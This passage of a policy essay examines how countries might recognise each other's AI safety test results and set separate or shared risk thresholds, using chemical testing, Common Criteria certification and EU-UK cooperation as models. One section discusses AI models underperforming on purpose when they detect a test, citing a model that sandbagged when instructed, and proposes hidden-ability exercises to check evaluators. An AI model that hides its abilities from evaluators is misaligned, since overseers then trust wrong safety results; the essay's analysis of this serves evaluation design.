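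The European Union's "acceptable" risk might also be too vague. A limit has to be precise enough to tell whether a filter would meet it or a ban is needed, though it doesn't have to be a number. In the earlier cybercrime example, a filter that stopped six of the ten added attacks would meet the government's limit, so a ban would restrict trade more than necessary. Nobody could have made that comparison if the government had said only that it wanted "safe AI".

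Equivalence would let one country rely on filters and another on checking users' identities, as long as both reduced harm by the required amount. The exporting country would have to prove that its safeguards did so, but researchers can measure how many parasites survive freezing much more easily than how many attacks a filter prevents. Until such measurements improve, claims of equivalence for AI safeguards will rest largely on expert estimates.

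### Security certificates that count only up to a level

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products such as firewalls and encrypted drives. A laboratory examines the product, a national scheme issues a certificate, and the other countries in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement recognise the certificate. The arrangement had 36 participants by August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025). Many of them accept certificates but do not issue them. In March 2023, 18 national schemes could issue certificates.

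Evaluators can examine a product at seven levels of assurance. A higher level means that they looked more closely at its design and testing, not that it has more security features. Recognition normally stops at the second level, but it can go higher if the product meets a shared protection profile, a document that sets the security requirements for one type of product and often comes with instructions for testing them. Common Criteria's *Certified Products* explains that a certificate at level three or higher without a shared profile counts as level two abroad, so other governments don't have to give the company credit for the more thorough evaluation.

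All the participants agreed in the CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012) that shared profiles would help make results repeatable and comparable, but two countries objected to limiting everything else to level two. The statement also says that security should improve without much effect on the price of ordinary products or how soon they are available. A deeper evaluation probably depends more on the evaluators' skill and on how much of the design they see, so one country's certificate is harder for another to interpret. A shared profile reduces this problem by specifying what everyone should look for.

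Each government still decides which products to buy and whether a certificate gives it enough confidence. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 but continues to recognise foreign ones. Its cybersecurity centre said that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant, because security also depends on how organisations design their systems, detect attacks and respond to them. Even an accurate certificate for an AI model would have the same limitation.

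A similar division would suit AI. Countries could recognise each other's automatically graded tests once they had agreed on a profile covering the tasks, harness and token budget. Each country would still run its own expert red-teaming and uplift trials, or give foreign ones less weight, until countries had agreed on profiles for those too.

### Tests that last longer than the models

The arrangements for chemicals and computer security share four conditions:

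| Condition | Chemicals | Computer security |
|---|---|---|
| A stable test | OECD Test Guidelines | The Common Criteria standard and shared profiles |
| Competent laboratories | Good Laboratory Practice, with national monitoring | Laboratories evaluate products under a national scheme |
| Peer checks | The OECD evaluates each monitoring programme | Participants accept a scheme before it can issue recognised certificates |
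| A way to suspend trust | No duty to accept data from a country that hasn't passed | Certificates normally move to an archive after five years |

The first condition is difficult to meet for AI models because they change so quickly. A developer can change a hosted model's settings or safeguards without changing its name, whereas an old pesticide study can still be useful because the substance is the same ten years later.

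Writing a shared test also takes time. The Common Criteria profile for biometric products took about a year to go from public draft to first version. The one for dedicated security components, which store things like cryptographic keys, took nearly four years from the first draft document. A developer that finished a new model every two months, roughly Anthropic's pace, would complete six in the first period and more than 20 in the second.

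Countries could keep a test's procedure stable and change its tasks. For example, institutes might agree on how to choose a harness, count refusals and report uncertainty, then replace 20 of a test's 100 tasks every three months. The other 80 would let them check whether the new version was harder. This wouldn't work forever, since models might solve every task or learn the old answers in training, but it would be much faster than negotiating a new test for each model.

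### Who may call themselves a competent AI tester

Accreditation bodies often assess laboratories against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, and can withdraw accreditation if a laboratory's work deteriorates. Each accreditation covers particular kinds of test, so an AI institute might need separate accreditations for cyber and biological tests.

Companies can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that issue the certificates. But the certificate covers a company's procedures and doesn't show that a model is below a capability threshold or that an evaluator could find a dangerous ability.

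*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) points to a collection of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and says that companies don't know which firms to hire to check their compliance. It proposes making certification and assurance the "unifying layer" between different countries' rules. Its plan for governments schedules systems for trust and verification for months 24 to 48, and cross-border integration for months 36 to 60. For a government that started at publication in November 2025, the cross-border stage would run from late 2028 to late 2030.

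Many governments also have little testing capacity to accredit. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a review led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, covers 24 countries. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The reviewers used only public information, so they may have missed confidential testing. They call for countries to coordinate evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and others can review it.

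Bangladesh, Cyprus and Ukraine joined Common Criteria in 2025 as countries that accept security certificates without issuing them. This suggests that not every country needs its own laboratories. Small countries could likewise accept foreign AI test results if they had a say in the method and some way to question a result.

### When all the laboratories agree and are wrong

If ten competent laboratories find the same level of toxicity in a chemical, the result is probably right. Matching results don't give the same assurance for an AI model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Ten institutes could follow the same procedure correctly and all get a low score because the model performed below its ability in every test. Their agreement would then give governments more confidence in a wrong result. OpenAI's Astra has performed below its ability when instructed to, so this is a practical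 problem even if models rarely do it unprompted.

Ordinary peer checks look at whether a laboratory followed its procedure, but AI institutes also need to know whether the procedure can uncover a hidden ability. Organisers could test this by training a model to solve 40 of 100 tasks only when testers question it in a particular way. They would send the model to each institute without revealing how to question it. An institute that got the model to solve 38 tasks would pass, while one that got five would have to improve its methods before others accepted its results.

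Even a good score on this exercise wouldn't prove that an institute could catch a model that hides its abilities in a way nobody has thought of. Chemical regulators rarely face this problem, because a substance's toxicity doesn't normally depend on whether it is being tested. For AI models, governments would also need evidence from outside the test, such as monitoring of how the model behaves after release.

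### Tests that foreigners may not see

Secrecy limits what a second government can check, especially in biological and cyber tests. An importing government that sees only a test's conclusion would know less than a chemical regulator who receives the study.

Governments could let a few cleared foreign experts read the full report, as Britain and Canada plan to do with some sensitive reports through the Five Eyes. Or the importing country could write its own secret tasks, send them to the institute that has the model and receive only the scores. The developer would keep control of the model, and the importing country would know that nobody had trained the model on its tasks, though it would still have to trust the institute to run them properly.

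The level-two rule offers a simpler answer, which is to give a secret result less weight. A government might accept a foreign report that a model broke into a hardened system, because one real success shows that the ability exists. It could be more sceptical of a secret report that the model had failed, since the testers may have used a weak harness or given up early. This would err on the side of safety, but a country that wanted to keep out a foreign model could abuse it by citing a secret finding of danger that the developer could not challenge. Australia at least had to publish its reasons for banning salmon, so Canada could point out what was missing.

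### Withdrawing trust in time

Recognition is safer when a country can stop it. Since 2019, mutually recognised Common Criteria certificates have stayed on the main list for five years unless someone extends them. Five years would be far too long for an AI model. Even one year might be too long, because users can give an unchanged model better tools and more attempts.

AI test results would need to expire after certain events as well as on set dates. A recognised result could lapse if the developer changes the model or weakens its safeguards, if someone reports a serious incident, or if later tests raise the score by more than an agreed margin. The government relying on the result would then decide whether to restrict the model while institutes repeated the test. It could also suspend an institute that failed a peer check without rejecting the rest of that country's work.

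This works only if a government can act on the new information. When a regulator loses confidence in a chemical study, it can stop sales and ask for another study. A developer can similarly withdraw a model it hosts and have it retested, but it cannot withdraw a model whose weights it has published. A country should therefore demand more evidence before relying on a foreign test of an open-weight model, and should ask for it before the model is released.

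## The European Union and the United Kingdom: shared methods, separate limits

The European Union and the United Kingdom use the same American models but regulate them differently, so they are good candidates for sharing methods while keeping separate limits. In March 2025 the EU's AI Office was preparing to enforce the AI Act, but had not carried out a technical evaluation and was still looking for a lead scientific adviser. The UK AI Security Institute had evaluated 16 models but had no power to restrict any of them.

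That month Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, proposed how the two bodies could work together. They describe four levels of engagement and apply each one to thresholds:

| Level | Meaning | For thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Staff from both bodies solve a common problem together | Research jointly how to measure a model's risks and set thresholds |
| Coordination | Each body adapts its work to fit the other's and avoid duplication | Align methods so that each can recognise the other's measurements of risk |
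| Communication | Each informs the other without expecting it to change course | Share methods of measuring risk and related research |
| Separation | Each acts alone | Set thresholds according to domestic priorities and risk tolerance |

Collaboration suits urgent problems that neither body can solve alone and that involve little sensitive information. Working separately makes sense when information is sensitive, priorities differ, or the burden of joint work would outweigh its benefits. The two bodies could also recognise each other's test results and agree on who evaluates which system. But where a method is uncertain, Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that each body interpret the results separately. The Network's pilot supports this advice, since the institutes found Singapore's scoring error only because three of them had run the same test.

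Thurnherr and colleagues suggest keeping pre-release tests of national security threats separate and aligning only their less sensitive parts. This is the proposal's greatest weakness, because those tests supply much of the evidence for the highest biological and cyber thresholds.

They are also unclear about which limits may differ. In the text, they say the UK might want different thresholds from the EU for "localised risk" and describe such choices as political decisions, not scientific assessments. But their table lets each side tailor its thresholds without restricting this to localised risk. They don't define the term, but it presumably means harm that stays in the country that set the limit, such as a chatbot giving British benefit claimants wrong advice. The risks that the EU's Code requires every developer to consider, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, mostly cross borders.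 If only localised limits may differ, the EU and the UK would have little freedom to set different limits for the dangers that capability thresholds are meant to control.

### What the two sides have agreed since

The two bodies have tested models together through the international network of AI institutes. The AI Office and two other members ran the cyber tests in the July 2025 exercise on agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

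Their direct cooperation is looser. *EU-UK digital cooperation* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes their digital cooperation as mainly dialogue, exchanges of information and updates on new rules. The two sides have worked on shared approaches to measuring advanced AI and cooperate in the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The Commission also has a formal arrangement on online platforms with Ofcom, the British communications regulator. The briefing lists no such arrangement between the AI Office and the AI Security Institute, although Thurnherr and colleagues had suggested starting with a memorandum of understanding. The British institute signed a memorandum with its Australian counterpart in May 2026, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks*.

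A memorandum between the British institute and the AI Office might have helped the EU in April 2026. The institute published its tests of Mythos within six days of Anthropic's announcement, as Tech Policy Press reported. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited five months for access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. It got access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after release. The memorandum could have given Brussels the institute's unpublished findings while ENISA waited, provided that Anthropic allowed the institute to share them. The EU may soon have more to offer in return, because the Commission plans to have a secure testing platform ready by the end of 2026 (Techzine).

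At a summit in Brussels on 20 November 2026, the EU and the UK promised to launch a Digital Partnership that "could cover" AI security and safety. The commitment, quoted in techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?*, mentions neither thresholds nor recognition of test results. The launch should come early in 2027. ITPro's *UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* reports that the details are still open and that the leaders want to safeguard their "regulatory autonomy". The two sides could therefore share methods and set separate limits, but they have not committed to either.

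The EU and the UK went further on other subjects. Where they agree to cooperate on a supply chain, the UK will ensure "outcomes consistent with the relevant EU measures", partly to stop companies from getting round the rules. In December 2025 the Commission renewed, until December 2031, its finding that British data protection is essentially equivalent to the EU's. It could reach that finding because Britain has a data protection law to compare with the EU's. Britain has no comparable law on the most advanced AI models, so the Commission would have no British limit to recognise even if the British tests were excellent.

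### Facts that look like differences in tolerance

Suppose Country A tolerates $200 million a year in added losses from cybercrime and Country B tolerates $500 million. A's threshold is then a score of 60% on the hacking test and B's is 80%, based on the experts' figures in the earlier example.

B might defend its higher threshold by saying that its companies are less exposed to attack. That is a good reason, but it concerns how much harm a model would cause, not how much harm B accepts. Suppose B also tolerated only $200 million, but its companies repaired their software so quickly that a model raised the success rate of attacks only half as much as in A. B's threshold would then be about 73%. It would be the same if B's companies were as easy to break into as A's but recovered fast enough to halve the cost of each attack. A and B could use shared measurements to confirm or refute such claims,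 and A would have no reason to object to B's values.

Population matters too. If B has two and a half times A's population, the two countries accept the same loss per person. But B probably has more companies to attack. If it faces 2,500 attacks a year instead of 1,000, a model that scores 60% adds $500 million in losses there, and the two countries' thresholds are identical.

Other reasons do concern risk tolerance. B may expect larger benefits, perhaps because it is short of programmers or doctors, and may accept more harm in return. This is reasonable if the people who bear the risk share the benefits, but much less so if one developer gains and small businesses bear the losses.

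Consent can also justify a higher limit. Under British safety guidance, the highest tolerable yearly risk of death is 1 in 1,000 for workers but only 1 in 10,000 for the public, who have the risk imposed on them. Voters can accept a risk from AI through an elected government, but only if they know roughly what they are accepting, and neither the EU nor Britain has told them. The EU's Code lets developers propose the limit, and Britain has not legislated, so for now the public in both places bears the level of risk that the companies consider tolerable.

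### British and Dutch limits near hazardous plants

Legal tradition can make two countries' limits look further apart than they are. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set out the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the public's risk of death in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Dutch law sets a limit of 1 in a million a year for homes near hazardous plants. If 10,000 people lived exactly at the limit for 50 years, about 50 would die under the British figure, while the chance of any deaths under the Dutch figure would be about 39%.

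In practice, the gap is much smaller. British operators below the upper limit must still keep reducing the risk, as in the nuclear industry, whereas the Dutch system relies more on the limit itself. Ben Ale, a Dutch risk researcher who compared the two systems in 2005, traced much of the difference to the countries' legal and historical backgrounds.

The two countries also measure risk differently. Dutch analysts calculate the risk of death for an imaginary person who stays at one spot all year without protection. When the British regulator advises on building near a plant, it usually estimates a householder's chance of receiving a "dangerous dose", which would kill only some of those exposed. It advises against most new housing where that chance is above 10 in a million a year. This threshold is far closer to the Dutch limit than Britain's headline figure of 1 in 10,000 is. An official who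 compared only the headline figures would conclude that Britain accepts a hundred times as much risk.

The European Commission has already challenged the British approach in court, because British law requires employers to ensure safety only "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Commission thought EU law allowed only narrower exceptions, but the Court of Justice dismissed its case in 2007. Britain and the EU could have a similar disagreement about AI if one preferred a fixed score and the other a duty to keep reducing risk. Such a difference in legal form would be easy to defend, but it wouldn't by itself justify accepting more harm.

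While Britain was in the EU, it and the Netherlands regulated these plants under the same directive on major accidents, known as Seveso. The directive requires safety reports and safe distances from homes, but sets no common numerical limit on risk. It also requires countries to inform any neighbour that an accident could reach. Shared methods and separate limits have therefore worked in this field for decades, partly because an explosion at a chemical plant rarely does damage more than a few kilometres away. Harm from AI models is less local, since a model released in Rotterdam can help someone attack a hospital in Leeds.

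### What surveys of public attitudes show

Public values are the best reason for different limits, but they are hard to measure. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed adults in 25 countries about the growing use of AI in daily life. *How People Around the World View AI* reports that 50% in both the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea and a median of 34% across all 25 countries.

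A government could reasonably take these large differences as a sign that its public wants more caution or less, but officials can't work out from them where to put a threshold. Someone worried about AI in daily life may be thinking of lost jobs or fake videos, not cyberattacks. The question also didn't ask people to weigh harms against benefits. A South Korean who is excited about AI might still refuse to accept $500 million a year in added cybercrime, and a worried Italian might accept it in exchange for better medical care. General worries also don't show whether people would accept a small chance of a disaster.

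A government that wanted to know how much risk its public would accept could ask a representative group. It could describe the expected losses and benefits at several thresholds, give people time to question experts and ask them to choose a threshold. If the British and Dutch governments used the same descriptions, they could tell whether their publics disagreed, though each group would represent only its own country.

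### A model blocked in A and allowed in B

Suppose a developer's new model scores 65%. Linear interpolation gives a rise of 0.55 percentage points in the success rate of attacks, which adds $275 million a year in losses in each country. A blocks the model and B allows it. If the losses stay where each government expects them, both have applied their own values and neither has reason to object to the other's decision.

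But A's ban doesn't stop criminals in B or elsewhere from using the model against A's companies. If all the groups that target A can get the model, A loses the full $275 million, which is $75 million more than it agreed to bear. A also gives up the model's benefits, since its own companies can't legally use it. If 100 of the 1,000 groups work from inside A and the ban stops all of them, the loss falls only to about $248 million.

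The model adds $275 million in losses in B and the same in A, for a total of $550 million. That exceeds B's tolerance of $500 million, so B would have rejected the model if it had treated A's victims like its own. B set that tolerance by deciding how much loss its own public would bear, and it had no authority to decide this for A's public.

The case for letting each country set its own risk tolerance depends on where the harm falls. If the harm stays in country B, outsiders have little reason to interfere with a decision that B's public can reverse, but if it reaches country A, B is choosing a level of safety for A as well.

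### Copied weights and relocated companies

Publishing the model's weights would leave A much worse off, because B could no longer make the developer check users' identities or cut off a criminal group. A can ban possession of the weights, but extortion gangs would ignore a ban that law-abiding hospitals obey. The loosest national limit on open-weight models therefore applies, in effect, to every country.

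Separate limits also encourage regulatory arbitrage, in which a company moves to wherever the rules are easiest. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that fragmented approaches increase this risk. A developer in A could move to B and release the same model there. A would lose the jobs and its power to inspect the company, but would still face the attacks. Its government might then raise its threshold to 80% to win the company back, even though people in A were no more willing to accept cybercrime.

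Strict rules can spread as well. A developer that wants customers in a large market such as the EU may find it cheaper to meet EU rules everywhere than to run two versions of its model. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". The American order against Fable 5 likewise affected customers everywhere. But this depends on a company needing the strict country's market, so it does little about a developer that gives its model's weights away or sells only elsewhere.

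B may also be seeking a competitive advantage and describing it as tolerance. Outsiders can't observe B's motives, but they can check when it set its limit and how consistently it applies it. If B raised the limit from $200 million to $500 million a month after a developer offered to build a data centre there, its claim to be following public values is weak. The claim is stronger if B chose the figure before the offer, applies it to foreign models too and accepts similar risks from other technologies. The WTO's judges applied a similar consistency test to Australia's salmon ban. It isn't wrong for B to want investment, since jobs are a benefit, but A objects to bearing part of the cost while B gets the jobs.

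### The duty to prevent harm across borders

International law already limits what a country may allow on its territory. In the Trail Smelter case, a tribunal in 1941 held Canada responsible for fumes from a Canadian smelter that had damaged farms in Washington State. It found that no country may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury.

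The UN's International Law Commission wrote a more general version in 2001, in its articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. A state must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm to other states, or at least to minimise the risk. The articles explicitly cover a low probability of disastrous harm, which suits biological weapons well. They require a state to:

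- authorise the hazardous activity in advance;
- assess the harm it could do abroad;
- notify the states that it could affect;
- consult them about prevention, seeking a solution based on an "equitable balance of interests".

States haven't turned the articles into a treaty, and applying them to AI would be difficult. The articles cover only harm through "physical consequences". An AI-assisted attack that poisoned a city's water might qualify, but the stolen money in the example probably wouldn't. A smelter also causes damage by operating normally, whereas the model in the example causes it only because criminals misuse it. B could argue that the criminals are responsible. A could answer with the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights. But A would then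 have to show what B knew.

Proving causation would be an even larger obstacle. The model adds 5.5 successful attacks a year, which is not much more than the normal chance variation in the yearly total. After one bad year, A couldn't clearly show that B's decision had caused any of the losses.

The duties to assess, notify and consult are more useful because they apply before any damage occurs. B would have to estimate the losses in A as well as its own, send A the estimate and discuss safeguards before allowing the model. The articles wouldn't make A's $200 million binding, because a fair balance also includes B's benefits and the cost of prevention.

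### A common minimum with stricter national limits

Countries could go further and agree on a minimum level of protection that each may exceed. EU environmental law often requires member states to meet a common standard but generally lets them keep or adopt stricter measures.

In the example, the two countries might agree that neither will allow a model that adds more than $200 million a year in losses in the other. B could still tolerate $500 million at home. To allow the model that scores 65%, it would need safeguards that prevent about 27% of the added attacks on A:

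1 − ($200 million ÷ $275 million) = 27%

A model that scores 80% would need safeguards that prevent 60%. B couldn't count on safeguards lasting if the developer published the weights, so the limit for open-weight models would be a score of 60%. B would keep most of its freedom over hosted models and lose much of it over open-weight models, which roughly matches how far each can spread beyond its control.

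The arrangement would still reduce B's choice in practice. A filter that blocks attacks on A will usually block attacks on B too, so B's higher tolerance for cybercrime would rarely matter. It would matter for localised harm, such as poor advice from a chatbot used only in B. This division clarifies the allowance in Thurnherr and colleagues' proposal. Countries would set separate limits for harm within their own borders and share a common minimum for harm that crosses them. Thurnherr and colleagues also propose joint frameworks for responding to transnational risks.

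### Whether only like-minded states can share a threshold

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes a different group for each kind of standard. Safety thresholds would suit the 11 signatories of the Seoul Declaration, including the EU and the UK, because thresholds reflect the "risk appetite and values" of the countries that set them. The United States and China could agree on incident response plans, and a global group could work on methods for understanding how models function.

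| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
| United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response plans |
| Global membership | Low | High | Low | Methods for interpreting models |

A small group could probably agree sooner, and the EU and the UK seem natural members. Their leaders describe the two sides as "like-minded" in the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026). But countries that share democratic values can still accept different risks, as the British and Dutch figures for hazardous plants show. The EU and the UK also disagree about whether to have a general AI law.

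The low score for legitimacy is a more serious problem. A threshold shared by 11 signatories would affect people in other countries who had no part in choosing it, and it wouldn't bind a developer in China. If B were outside the group, A would still face its $275 million loss. A like-minded group is a good place to start and to work out how to state a limit, but it can't solve a cross-border problem if the models come from outside the group.

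### Too strict, too lax or captured

A common limit could be too strict if the most cautious country determined it. Suppose Country C will accept only $10 million a year in added losses. If B had to meet every affected country's limit, the model that scores 65% would need safeguards that stop more than 96% of the added attacks. One government could deprive the whole world of a useful model, including the poorer countries that need it most. The best way to avoid this is to set the minimum by a large majority after weighing benefits, rather than give each country a veto. C could adopt a stricter limit at home, but that wouldn't stop attacks from abroad.

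Others fear that the shared minimum will be too weak. If A, B and C must all consent, B has no reason to accept a limit below $500 million, and A gains nothing. Developers might then treat the official minimum as proof that their models are safe. Any agreement by consensus carries this risk, but a weak limit is still useful if some country would otherwise have none. B might also accept a stricter limit in return for something it wants, such as access to A's market or test results. The minimum should have a review date, because the first figure will rest on poor estimates.

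The third worry is capture, in which regulated companies gain control of the rules. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* describes most standards bodies as "industry-led and consensus-driven" and warns that they must balance broad participation against this risk. Governments could let developers help design the measurements, where their knowledge is useful, but exclude them from choosing how much harm the public should accept.

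A powerful state could also capture the process. CEPA, an American think tank, reports that governments don't want to depend on companies' own claims or on classified US assessments. In Pew's survey, a median of 53% of people trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. A limit that the United States or China set alone would therefore start with little public trust abroad.

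Setting limits nationally doesn't prevent regulatory capture either. If one developer provides a large share of B's investment and tax revenue, it may influence B's government more easily than it could influence twenty governments at once. B's $500 million limit might then reflect the developer's tolerance more than the public's, and A would have had no say in setting it.
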